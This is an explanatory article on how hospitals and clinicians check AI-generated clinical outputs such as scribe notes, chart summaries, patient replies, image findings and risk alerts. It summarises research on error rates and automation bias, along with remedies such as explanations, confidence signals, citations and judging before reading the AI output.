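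Larger health systems, by contrast, know how to test AI tools but have too many of them. According to TechTarget's *As AI tools multiply, health systems are centralizing AI management*, Inova Health in Virginia has about 70 AI features in use and adds 12 or more a month. It used to track them in Word documents and spreadsheets. Its vendors supplied performance reports, but each covered a single feature, so Inova couldn't easily compare them. Mount Sinai in New York has more than 100 live uses of AI, about a third of which it developed itself. A dedicated assurance laboratory tests its higher-risk tools for performance, bias and unintended harm before launch, and monitors them afterwards.

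Inova and Mount Sinai now use a commercial platform from Signal 1 to organise this work. Inova helped develop it. At first, Inova's staff had to work out the data connections and measures for each tool separately, so they and Signal 1 created standard sets of measures. Jon McManus, Inova's chief data and AI officer, says these cover about 95% of what a tool usually needs. Adding tools to the monitoring system took roughly six to eight weeks. Mount Sinai was about six weeks into its project when TechTarget spoke to it. It is starting with four very different technologies and will compare the platform with its existing process before it expands. Neither health system has reported how many errors the platform found or how many hours it saved.

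Software can do much of the measuring. Signal 1 says the measures for a generative tool may include whether an output is complete and whether the source information supports it. A clinician still has to judge whether a missing detail could hurt the patient, and Robbie Freeman, Mount Sinai's chief digital transformation officer, says the full assurance process can't yet be automated.

Checking samples takes more clinician time as a hospital adds tools. Suppose two clinicians each spend ten minutes on each of 50 outputs per tool every three months. One tool would take about 17 hours a quarter, and 70 tools would take nearly 4,700 hours a year, which is more than two clinicians working full-time on reviews. If the hospital added 12 tools a month and retired none, it would have 214 after a year and need about eight full-time clinicians to review them.

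Many of those tools will be schedulers or billing aids that don't need clinical review, so sorting them by risk cuts the total considerably. But reviewing the rest takes skill, and BMJ Future Health (2026) describes clinicians, the obvious reviewers, as already caring for patients at the limits of their time and attention. A hospital that adds chart review to their duties without taking anything away will probably get hurried reviews, which are more likely to let bad outputs through. The committee should therefore ask for the reviewers' names and paid hours before it approves a high-risk tool. If the department can't supply them, the hospital isn't ready to run the tool.

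## Reviewing an individual output during care

When a review of sampled outputs misses a rare error, the clinician treating the patient is the next person who could notice it, and she usually has minutes to do so. The errors she finds depend largely on what she compares the output with.

### The steps of a review

A treating clinician who receives an output should

1. confirm that the patient and the task fall within the statement of permitted use;
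2. compare the output with its source, such as the recording, the original notes or the scan;
3. compare it with the patient, by asking or examining;
4. look for what is missing;
5. accept, change or reject it, and record the reason where it matters.

A clinician can often decide within seconds whether to use an output by checking the tool's permitted use. The example statement for the sepsis alert excludes women who gave birth in the past six weeks. If a score still appears for one of them, her nurse should disregard it and assess her as usual.

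Checking the record and checking with the patient catch different errors. Suppose the record still lists a blood pressure drug that a patient has stopped taking. A summary that includes the drug matches the record but is wrong, and the patient can correct it if someone asks her. But she probably doesn't know her last potassium result, so the clinician has to look that up.

A clinician can catch omissions by deciding what an output must contain before reading it, as sample reviewers do. After a clinic visit, a doctor might recall why the patient came, any drug changes, the tests ordered and when the patient should return, then check that the draft includes each of them.

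A reason is worth recording when the clinician rejects an alert or a treatment recommendation, when a colleague will act on an output the clinician has changed, or when the same fault could affect other patients. A corrected spelling needs no explanation. *Enhancing Physician Resilience to Generative AI* (Pan, Liu and Liu, 2026), which proposes a framework for physicians who work with generative AI, calls for free-text boxes that prompt for clinical specifics. A note such as "kidney function rechecked at 2 pm" gives a colleague information they can use, unlike "reviewed and agreed".

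The likely errors, and the places to look for them, vary with the kind of output.

| Output | Typical errors | Source to check | What reading the output alone can't reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit note drafted from a recording | Omitted symptom, invented examination, wrong drug or side, a relative's details | Transcript or recording, the clinician's memory, the orders she placed | Anything left out; an interpreter's mistake |
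| Chart summary | Omitted diagnosis, old plan presented as current, invented reason | Original notes, results, current drug list | A document that never reached the software |
| Draft reply to a patient | False reassurance, advice against local protocol, facts about the wrong person | The patient's full message, the record, the local protocol | A symptom the patient didn't mention |
| Image finding | False or missed finding, wrong side, old image | The image, earlier images, the patient | Abnormalities the software didn't mark |
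| Risk alert | False alarm, score calculated from old readings, unsuitable action | Current vital signs, the time of each reading, the patient | Patients who got no alert |

### Visit notes

In July and August 2024, 31 physicians at UC Davis Health used an AI scribe, software that records a consultation and drafts the note, for 7,545 clinic notes. They graded 356 of the drafts. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports omissions in 18% of the graded drafts and hallucinations (invented content) in 11.5%. In 9.3%, the software misattributed real information or wrongly included it. One draft attributed a spouse's anxiety medication to the patient. Another included an instruction to start aspirin for ankle pain, which the doctor had never planned.

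The physicians judged that 5.3% of the drafts contained an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. For a doctor who sees 20 patients a day, that is about one draft a day. The physicians were volunteers who graded their own notes, typically about four hours after the visit, so they may have missed omissions of things they had forgotten. The software is also two years old.

Other studies give very different rates, partly because they count different things. *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* found errors in 31 of 44 drafts (70%), with an average of 2.9 errors per draft, whereas the UC Davis physicians had no quality concerns about 68% of their drafts. One example of an error in the first study was an ear examination recorded without specifying which ear. *Beyond human ears*, a 2025 article on the risks of AI scribes, notes that some researchers count only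 factual inaccuracies as hallucinations, while others include omissions and inconsistencies. A committee therefore can't rank products by comparing rates from separate studies.

In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) gave seven scribes the same eight acted consultations and checked the results against accurate transcripts. Omissions made up 83.8% of all errors. Doctors rated only 5.3% of the omissions as serious, compared with 18.8% of the hallucinations, but omissions were so common that they still accounted for 60% of the serious errors. A reviewer who looks only for invented statements, such as one scribe's record that a non-smoker smoked a pipe, would miss most of the serious errors.

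The Office of the Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes a test that the province ran before approving 20 AI scribes for purchase. Evaluators checked each scribe's notes from the same two simulated conversations. In at least one conversation, 12 of the 20 scribes recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed, nine invented content, and 17 missed important details about the patient's mental health. Evaluators counted a scribe as faulty if it made the mistake once, so the results do not mean that 60% of the notes contain a wrong drug. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, relays a caution that the findings apply to tools in use through summer 2025.

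Clinicians' corrections suggest what to check first. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 visits at UC Irvine's medical centre. About 40% of the edits concerned tests, procedures or orders, 30% symptoms, 27% medications and 9% names or other identifying details, and one edit could fall into several categories. In one example, a clinician changed "one pump" of an epilepsy drug to 500 mg. But this method misses errors that nobody noticed.

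The amount of editing doesn't show how carefully a doctor reviewed an AI draft. At UC Davis, physicians left 14.9% of 960 notes unedited. Some may have signed without reading, but many drafts needed no correction, and a careful reader would have left those unedited too.

Even a doctor who was in the room and reads the note carefully will miss some errors. Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026), in *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, recorded acted consultations between an English-speaking clinician and Spanish-speaking patients, with 20 deliberate interpreting mistakes. Two AI scribes carried 55% and 60% of the mistakes into their notes. In one scene, the clinician asked about black stools or bright red blood, either of which can mean bleeding in the gut. The interpreter asked only about red blood, and the patient answered no. Both scribes recorded that the patient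 had no black stools.

The clinician would probably have approved that sentence, because she remembered asking the question and hearing "no". Only the patient, or someone who understood both languages, could have corrected it. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, recommends telling patients that they can review AI-assisted content. That check would work best here if the patient got the note in Spanish.

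### Chart summaries

A doctor can check an AI-drafted visit note against what she remembers of the visit. But she often requests a chart summary because she doesn't know the patient, so she can't check it from memory.

At UC San Diego Health, ten physicians tested a summary tool and wrote comments on 147 of its outputs. *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review* (Kahl, Frieden and colleagues, 2026) reports 46 comments about missing information and five about hallucinations or other errors. One of the five was about a summary that misstated the severity of a narrowed heart valve. The physicians chose what to mention, so the true numbers could be higher, particularly for omissions.

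The tool used a March 2023 version of GPT-4 that could handle only a few notes at once, and 27 comments were about that limit. Newer models can take in far more text. But a larger limit would not have stopped one summary from leaving out that a patient was being assessed for a kidney transplant, because the tool had been given the note with that information.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that 47% of 100 AI summaries of emergency visits omitted clinically relevant information. It also describes a summary that gave an outdated plan. A doctor handing over the patient had planned to wait for laboratory results and psychiatric advice, but the final plan was discharge. To catch this kind of error, a reader has to check when the source note was written as well as what it says.

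An invented reason can be just as misleading. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, a study of simulated primary care records, describes an AI summary that said a doctor had increased a diabetes drug because the disease was getting worse. In the record, the doctor had increased it because the patient tolerated the starting dose. The summary named the right drug, but the next doctor might have added another to treat a decline that hadn't happened. Clinicians made mistakes too, and reviewers found 12 inaccuracies in their summaries and 11 in the AI summaries.

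Hallucinations can be a bigger problem than omissions. In *Implementation of an AI-Assisted Workflow for Rehabilitation Discharge Summary Creation*, a 2026 evaluation at a Japanese hospital, reviewers found 19 hallucinations, 10 of them major, and only one omission. A hospital should find out which errors its own tool makes before telling clinicians what to look for.

### How physicians shaped the assistant at Saint-Luc

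A hospital can design the tool to make these checks easier. Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc, a university hospital in Brussels, built a language-model assistant into its record system. *Implementation of large language models in electronic health records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes the role of the hospital's "EHR champions", a network of physicians from several specialties who help with the electronic health record.

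The hospital first held workshops in which physicians proposed and ranked uses for the assistant. They most wanted easier access to information, so the developers concentrated on finding and summarising it. The champions took part from defining those uses to testing the interface. Before launch, they tried the assistant in a one-hour session, and the team used their comments to make final changes. The champions also try each new model in real clinical work for a set period, after which the hospital releases it to everyone or rejects it.

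Each answer lists the documents the assistant consulted, with links that open outside documents within the record system. The links make it much quicker to check a doubtful statement. The list helps less with omissions, because a doctor has to notice that a document is missing from it. One physician in the pilot commented that the assistant seemed to have access to imaging reports but not pathology. The hospital traced a reported omission to pathology results that its system hadn't indexed correctly.

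The assistant also has limits that a user can't infer from a fluent answer. It reads at most 20 of the hospital's own documents for a patient, fewer if they are long, plus the ten most recent documents from outside the hospital. If a patient has a long history, it may not read the document that records an important operation. An hour of testing might not reveal this, so it makes sense that the champions also test models on real patients.

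The 28 physicians in the one-month pilot reported only one hallucination, a statement that doctors were considering palliative care. It was not in the notes but happened to be true. A doctor who knew that could keep the sentence, but a colleague who didn't know the patient would have no grounds to accept it.

That single report is weak evidence of how often the assistant invents things, because physicians rated only 47 of 815 answers (5.8%). One physician rated an answer positively while complaining that it had left out the details of an eye operation. Users gave even less feedback after the hospital-wide launch. Clinicians may correct an error for their own patient without reporting it, so the next user may encounter the same one.

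### Replies, images and alerts

A draft reply to a patient can be unsafe even when every fact in it is correct. Pan and colleagues give the example of a health system whose AI drafts replies about new symptoms and side effects. Some drafts are too reassuring, miss signs that the patient needs urgent care, or conflict with the local protocol. Suppose a patient writes that her calf has been sore since an operation. A draft that recommends rest and paracetamol suits a strained muscle, but she may not have mentioned that the calf is swollen, which could mean a blood clot. The nurse has to ask her about swelling because she can't find that out by rereading the draft.

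The nurse should also check whom the message is about. If a mother writes about her son from her own account, the draft may rely on her allergies and medicines instead of his. These checks take time, and Griot and colleagues cite an earlier pilot in which AI-drafted replies did not measurably reduce workload.

For an image finding, the radiologist checks the name, date and side, then looks at the whole image, including the parts the software didn't mark. If the software reports a pneumothorax in a patient who has a chest tube, she makes sure it hasn't just detected the tube. The treating doctor then checks whether the finding fits the patient. If the software marks a pneumothorax on the left but breath sounds are faint on the right, someone needs to look at the image again.

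The source of an error is less clear when a language model describes scans from written reports without seeing the images. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists found hallucinations in eight cases, including imaging findings that were absent from the reports the model had read. A cardiologist can catch these by reading the reports, but if a report is wrong, she would have to check the images.

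When a risk alert appears, the nurse checks when staff took the readings behind the score, takes new ones and examines the patient. She then has to judge the recommended action separately from the score, as Hart did when he refused to give fluids to a dialysis patient. Reviewing alerts can't help patients the software didn't flag, so nurses still need to make their ordinary observations.

### A chemotherapy dose

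Some outputs need more than one reviewer. Pan and colleagues describe a cancer service in which generative AI drafts a chemotherapy dose for a patient with declining kidney function and changing laboratory results. The dose is plausible, but it may not reflect the hospital's protocol, a recent dose adjustment or the trend in the results.

Their framework allows software to send routine monitoring reminders by itself within set rules, and to flag drug interactions if a clinician reviews each flag. For chemotherapy dosing, it may only supply information or options. The responsibilities are as follows:

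- The physician **decides** the dose. The patient has the final say where the choice depends on her own preferences.
- The physician **verifies** the history, laboratory trends and reasons not to give the drug, with a pharmacist's help. Pharmacists, nurses and other specialists then join a short review of whether the plan is safe and workable.
- The physician **signs**, with an explicit statement that she has reviewed the dose. An audit log records what each colleague contributed.

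If treatment can't wait for the full review, the team either quickly confirms the output, with each person's role clear, or documents a review afterwards.

A second person helps only if she checks the facts as well as the arithmetic. Suppose, as an illustration, that the drug is carboplatin, which doctors often dose with the formula

dose in mg = target exposure × (kidney filtration rate + 25).

With a target of 5 and last week's filtration rate of 60, the dose is 5 × (60 + 25) = 425 mg. If the rate has since fallen to 40, the dose should be 5 × (40 + 25) = 325 mg, so the draft is about 31% too high. A pharmacist who repeats the calculation with last week's rate will also get 425 mg and approve the error, so she needs to look up the newest result herself. Even the newest result may overstate kidney function, because estimates from a blood test lag behind when kidneys are failing quickly.

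Pan and colleagues acknowledge that they have no evidence yet of how their proposed framework affects patients or workload. They also warm that its checks could delay urgent care if hospitals apply them too broadly. The framework seems too lenient in treating summaries of medication histories as low-risk and easy to verify. In another of the paper's scenarios, a summary leaves out a recent medication change, and a doctor relying on it to prescribe could hardly detect the omission by reading the summary alone.

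### When clinicians review, and which outputs

Hospitals can arrange review in several ways, which differ in what they cost and what they miss.

| Design | Time it takes | Errors it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | A reading of every output, which delays urgent ones | Omissions, and anything a hurried reader overlooks |
| Own judgement before seeing the output | A full assessment plus a comparison | Errors that the clinician and the tool share |
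| AI as second reader | The ordinary work plus a second look at disagreements | Cases both miss, and correct prompts that the clinician dismisses |
| Review of flagged cases only | Much less than reviewing everything | Every case the tool wrongly leaves unflagged |
| Later audit | No delay to care, but staff time afterwards | Every error, until the audit finds it |

**Approval before release** is the usual design for AI-drafted notes and replies, and the time it takes depends on how carefully clinicians read the drafts. Griot and colleagues cite a rollout of AI scribes to more than 7,000 Kaiser Permanente physicians that saved about one minute of work in the record per visit. Spending one more minute checking each draft would cancel that saving. A hospital that bought a scribe to save time therefore has a reason not to ask how thorough the reviews are.

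Ontario's doctors had guidelines on reviewing AI scribes' notes but didn't have to confirm in the software that they had done so. The Auditor General recommended requiring this confirmation, and the province's purchasing agency agreed to study whether it was feasible. The requirement would remind doctors to review the draft, but they could still tick the box without reading it.

**Forming a judgement before reading the AI's output** protects a clinician from being swayed by a persuasive draft. Pan and colleagues describe a summary for a breathless patient that presents several unlikely diagnoses as one coherent story. A doctor who reads it first may spend the visit checking that story. If she first writes down the causes she thinks likely, she can see where the summary differs from her list and ask why. This saves her no time on the diagnosis, though, and experiments still need to test reviewers'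 accuracy to show how much the extra effort helps.

**AI as second reader** and **review of flagged cases only** can produce opposite results with the same software. In an example with invented numbers, 50 of 1,000 chest X-rays show a pneumothorax. The software flags 40 of those 50 and 95 of the other 950. A radiologist working alone finds 45 of the 50 with no false alarms and spends two minutes on each X-ray.

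| | X-rays read | Radiologist's time | Cases missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist alone | 1,000 | 33 hours | 5 |
| AI as second reader | 1,000, and 99 of them again | 37 hours | 1 |
| Flagged cases only | 135 | 4.5 hours | 14 |

When the software acts as second reader, it prompts the clinician to look again at four of the five cases she missed and at 95 normal X-rays. If she instead reads only the X-rays it flags, she saves almost 29 hours, but missed cases rise from five to 14 because she never sees ten cases and misses four of the 40 she does see. A hospital can avoid these extra misses by having her read every X-ray and using the flags only to decide which ones she reads first.

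The second-reader result is probably too optimistic. The calculation assumes that the radiologist and the software miss cases independently of each other, but a very small pneumothorax is hard for both to see. She also has to recognise four real cases among 99 prompts, and after dozens of false ones she may stop looking closely.

**Later audit** suits actions that are easy to reverse, such as booking a routine follow-up appointment. If an audit shows that the software keeps choosing the wrong clinic, staff can rebook the patients. An audit would come too late to stop a wrong chemotherapy dose.

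A hospital can also combine these designs within a single output. A doctor might approve a drafted note as a whole but use a checklist to confirm each drug, dose and side of the body separately, since errors there can do the most harm. But if the software builds the checklist from its own draft, a drug missing from the draft will also be missing from the checklist. A list of the prescriptions and tests she actually ordered would give her an independent record to check the draft against.

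## How often reviewers catch AI errors, and what helps

Reading a draft protects a patient only if the clinician notices its errors. To measure how often this happens, researchers plant errors in AI outputs, give the outputs to clinicians in simulated work and count the errors they miss. Detection rates vary widely, and some are low enough that every hospital should measure its own staff's rate instead of assuming one.

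### Faulty replies to patients

Biro and colleagues' 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* is the simulation closest to everyday review. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinics in the Baltimore-Washington area worked through 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending" it.

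Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts that contained errors. One had a typo in a drug's name, and another gave outdated advice about Covid-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth attributed a child's symptoms to a stomach bug when they were textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a complication of diabetes that can kill within days.

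At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each error, and on average they missed the errors in two-thirds of the faulty drafts. Only five caught the child's ketoacidosis, and only one physician corrected all four drafts. Between 35% and 45% sent the faulty drafts unedited, so several of those who missed an error must have edited the draft without fixing it. Afterwards, 90% said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use.

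The study was small and used fictitious patients, so a careless reply could not have harmed anyone. A doctor who knows the child might do better. But more than a fifth of the drafts contained errors, and if frequent errors keep people alert, doctors may do worse when errors are rarer. Because all the physicians had drafts, the study can't show how many mistakes they would have made without them. Some might have mistaken the child's illness for a stomach bug even without a draft.

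### Faulty advice about a diagnosis

Randomised trials can separate the effect of bad advice from the difficulty of the case. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial run in Pakistan from June to August 2025. Forty-four physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

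Physicians who got unaltered advice averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those who got faulty advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. These averages cover six cases, and both groups got unaltered advice in three of them. If the errors affected scores only on the other three, the drop on those cases was about twice as large.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier and much larger trial, which used an image model. In it, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was causing a patient's breathing to fail. Without AI, they were right 73% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised that by 2.9 percentage points, but predictions from models the researchers had deliberately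 biased lowered it by 11.3 points. One biased model rated pneumonia as likely whenever the patient was 80 or older.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of how suspicious they looked. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each mammogram, which they believed came from an AI system but which the researchers had chosen. The first ten suggestions were all correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

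| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases when the AI's suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a 2026 breast-imaging simulation with 20 residents, also found much less automation bias among those with more training.

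These percentages shouldn't be applied to a working mammography service. Sánchez (2026) notes in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a critical review of AI and clinical reasoning, that systems in clinical use produce far fewer wrong suggestions than 12 in 40. Diagnostic Imaging also reports that the researchers didn't have the radiologists read the images without suggestions, so we can't tell how many of the 12 they would have misread unaided.

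Later work suggests that AI software can also mislead clinicians when it marks nothing. In an eye-tracking study, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service read 60 examinations with and without AI. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time. The study was small, and its cases included an unusually large share of AI errors. Still, it suggests that even a radiologist who reads every image may not pay full attention to the parts the AI leaves unmarked.

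Other experiments give much lower rates, partly because researchers calculate them differently. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a sample, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their answer. Across 560 assessments, wrong AI estimates led them to abandon a correct answer 38 times, or about 7%. But the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right, so 7% isn't the rate at which experts accepted wrong advice. Correct AI estimates led them to correct a wrong answer 29 times, so the AI introduced slightly more errors than it helped correct.

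Real care also provides some reassuring evidence. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared specialists' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could hardly tell the two sets apart, which is evidence that the specialists didn't copy the chatbot's output wholesale. It doesn't show that they caught the chatbot's mistakes, because a few accepted errors wouldn't make the notes look different overall.

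### Why reviewers miss errors

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives two general explanations for why people miss AI errors. They may overlook signs that something is wrong, or they may believe the system's judgement is better than their own. Researchers have also proposed more specific causes but have tested few of them.

*Stuck on Suggestions* tested the effect of time pressure. About 7% of assessments went from right to wrong whether or not the experts were short of time, but those under pressure ended up further from the true value. The similar error rates don't quite fit earlier research on automation, summarised in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), which found that people skip independent checks most when their attention is stretched. A time limit on a single estimate may not reproduce the demands on a ward nurse whom several people need at once.

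Anchoring means giving too much weight to an initial answer. A doctor who reads a draft before thinking about the message starts from the draft's diagnosis and often adjusts it too little. But she can also anchor on her own first impression and dismiss a correct suggestion. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, offered this as one reason physicians gained so little from GPT-4 in their trial, but they didn't test it.

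Biro and colleagues suspected that physicians missed errors partly because most of the drafts were sound, which might have made the physicians less vigilant. That is plausible, but everyone received the same mixture of drafts, so the study couldn't test this. A test would put errors in 20% of one group's drafts and 1% of another's, then compare the share of errors each group caught. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions, which may have made the radiologists more trusting, but they had no comparison group that started without them.

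The evidence on whether fluent wording increases automation bias is weaker still. Sánchez found no study that tested this directly. In *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning*, some trainee general practitioners in Germany said that plausible, well-phrased answers could sway them, and three recalled cases in which an AI's output nearly had. But people are not very good at judging what influences them. A proper test would show clinicians the same wrong answer in polished and clumsy versions.

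Finally, the reviewer may have nothing to check the output against. Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why AI helps more with images than with open-ended diagnosis. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it, but a doctor checking a proposed diagnosis has to redo much of the reasoning. His hypothesis is consistent with research, cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, in which people deferred to an algorithm more when its output was harder to verify.

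But it can't explain why 15 of the 20 physicians missed the ketoacidosis, because the signs they could see were enough to reject the draft.

Incorrect advice can also mislead physicians when they think it comes from a person. Sánchez describes an experiment in which physicians received the same incorrect advice, attributed either to an AI or to a human expert. Their accuracy fell by a similar amount in both cases. A hospital that replaces an AI's suggestion with a senior colleague's may therefore still have physicians following incorrect advice.

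### Training and explanations

Hospitals try training first. All 44 physicians in the Pakistani trial had completed 20 hours of it, covering what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically, but the planted errors still misled them. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether training reduced the errors' effect, but it does show that training doesn't guarantee a doctor will spot a bad recommendation.

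A second remedy is to display the AI's reasons. Jabbour and colleagues gave half the clinicians heatmaps, which colour the parts of an X-ray that the model relied on. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that some of these maps pointed to irrelevant features, such as low bone density in a patient over 80. A clinician who understood such a map should have distrusted the prediction. The biased models lowered accuracy by 9.1 points with heatmaps, compared with 11.3 points without them. The difference wasn't statistically significant, with a confidence interval from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better.

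The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes another null result, from a study of 35 neurosurgeons reading brain scans. AI predictions raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding a visual explanation raised it to 88.5%, a further gain too small to distinguish from chance.

Written explanations look more promising at first. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases without AI or with GPT-4's advice in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with short reasons, or step-by-step reasoning towards a single diagnosis. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 points over no AI. The gains from the bare diagnosis (5.0 points)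 and the list (2.5 points) weren't statistically significant.

GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning does not seem to have helped radiologists catch its mistakes. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed step-by-step advice 30.4% of the time and the bare diagnosis 30.6% of the time. With the ranked list of diagnoses, they followed the wrong top diagnosis 80% of the time, which is surprising because doctors use such lists to avoid settling on one answer too soon.

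Part of the benefit may have come from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it reasoned step by step, compared with 75% when it gave only a diagnosis and 65% for the top item on its ranked list. Step-by-step reasoning still had an advantage after a statistical adjustment for this difference. But the advantage was no longer significant when Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which GPT-4 was right in every format or wrong in every format. A hospital has reason to prefer step-by-step reasoning to a ranked list, but not to rely on it to expose errors.

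### Confidence signals and links to sources

The best result for a remedy comes from a 2026 preprint, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and, with each recommendation, a numerical accuracy rating and a green, amber or red light. The rating was the average from three language models of different families. This group's reasoning scores were 7.6 points higher than the other group's (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

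So the benefit might be small, and the trial can't show whether it came from the benchmark figure, the light or both. The trial also used errors that the researchers had inserted, which other models may spot more easily than ChatGPT's own mistakes, since models trained on similar text can share a misconception. A green light on a shared mistake could make reviewers more likely to accept it.

Links to sources should let doctors check an AI's answers themselves. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 questions unaided. For each question, they then saw an AI's answer with the passages it cited, judged whether the passages supported that answer, and could change their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 of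 their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of 521 right answers to wrong ones.

When physicians started with a wrong answer and the AI was correct, they adopted its answer in 34% of cases if no citation seemed to support it, and in 76.9% if at least one did. When they started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, they kept their own answer in 92% of cases if no citation seemed to support the AI's answer, but in only 34.8% if one did.

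The last two figures rest on only 25 and 23 decisions. The researchers also didn't randomise how convincing the citations were, so wrong answers with good-looking support may simply have belonged to harder questions. Still, the danger is plausible. A guideline may recommend the drug that the AI proposes, but for a different form of the disease. A doctor who clicks the link and finds the drug's name there may feel more certain than she should because she has checked the source.

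The AI was correct on 92.9% of questions when most physician raters found at least one supportive citation, and on 65.8% when they didn't. Citations are therefore worth including, provided the reviewer checks whether the cited passage fits the patient. *Real World Human-LLM Interactions* found only a weak relation between physicians' satisfaction with AI responses and the quality of the citations, so satisfaction is a poor guide to citation quality.

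### Judging first

The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' experiment and the pathology experts both gave their own answers before seeing the AI's. Both groups still changed some correct answers to wrong ones, so answering first doesn't prevent automation bias. It may reduce the bias, but neither experiment tested this because neither had a comparison group that saw the AI's answer first.

In a 2026 randomised trial summarised in *AI Consilium* (2026), Everett and colleagues compared using the AI for a first opinion with using it for a second. Physicians diagnosed better with the AI in either order than with conventional resources. A hospital can therefore ask doctors to think first and still keep the benefit of assistance. That is a decent argument for the practice where a mistake would be serious, but not evidence that doctors who think first catch more of the AI's errors.

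Having doctors record a diagnosis before they see the AI output makes its influence easier to review. If a doctor writes "heart failure" and changes it to "pneumonia" after reading the output, a later reviewer can see that the AI changed her mind and check whether it should have. If she reads the AI's draft first, nobody can tell what she would have thought without it.

### When assistance is still worth having

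Experiments with planted errors show AI at its worst because researchers choose how often it fails. Trials in real care include the cases where the AI was right, and in some of these trials patients clearly benefited.

The best example is MASAI, a Swedish breast-screening trial whose results Sánchez reviews. It randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and had 44% less reading to do. Cancers found between screenings, when women developed symptoms, were no more common with AI (1.55 per 1,000, compared with 1.76), which suggests that automation bias didn't cause radiologists to miss many cancers. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or the treatment of cancers that would never have caused harm.

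AI also helps doctors find adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. In a trial of 685 patients, software that marked suspicious spots during colonoscopy raised the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%. In a second trial of 1,058 patients, the share rose from 20.3% to 29.1%.

The results for open-ended diagnosis are more mixed. Goh and colleagues gave 50 physicians difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 scored 76% and those with conventional resources scored 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the physicians would have done better, on average, to copy its answers. *AI Consilium* reports that in a later trial by Goh's group, GPT-4 improved physicians' scores on decisions about patient care, though they took longer. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care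 Consultations* points out that most of this research uses written cases. In a live consultation, by contrast, doctors are still gathering information when the AI's suggestions arrive.

So a hospital that urges doctors to be sceptical may lose some of the good advice along with the bad. Jabbour and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate of where the balance lies. Suppose a share *b* of cases gets a biased prediction, which costs 11.3 points of accuracy, and the rest get a standard one, which adds 2.9. AI improves average accuracy when

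2.9 × (1 − *b*) > 11.3 × *b*,

which means that *b* must be below about 20%.

Even below that level, some patients may be worse off. In a hypothetical hospital, a model is biased only about patients aged 80 or over, who make up 15% of cases. Average accuracy rises by about 0.8 points, so the tool looks mildly helpful, but diagnoses for these older patients become 11.3 points less accurate. This happens even though the same clinicians do well when they review the model's predictions for everyone else.

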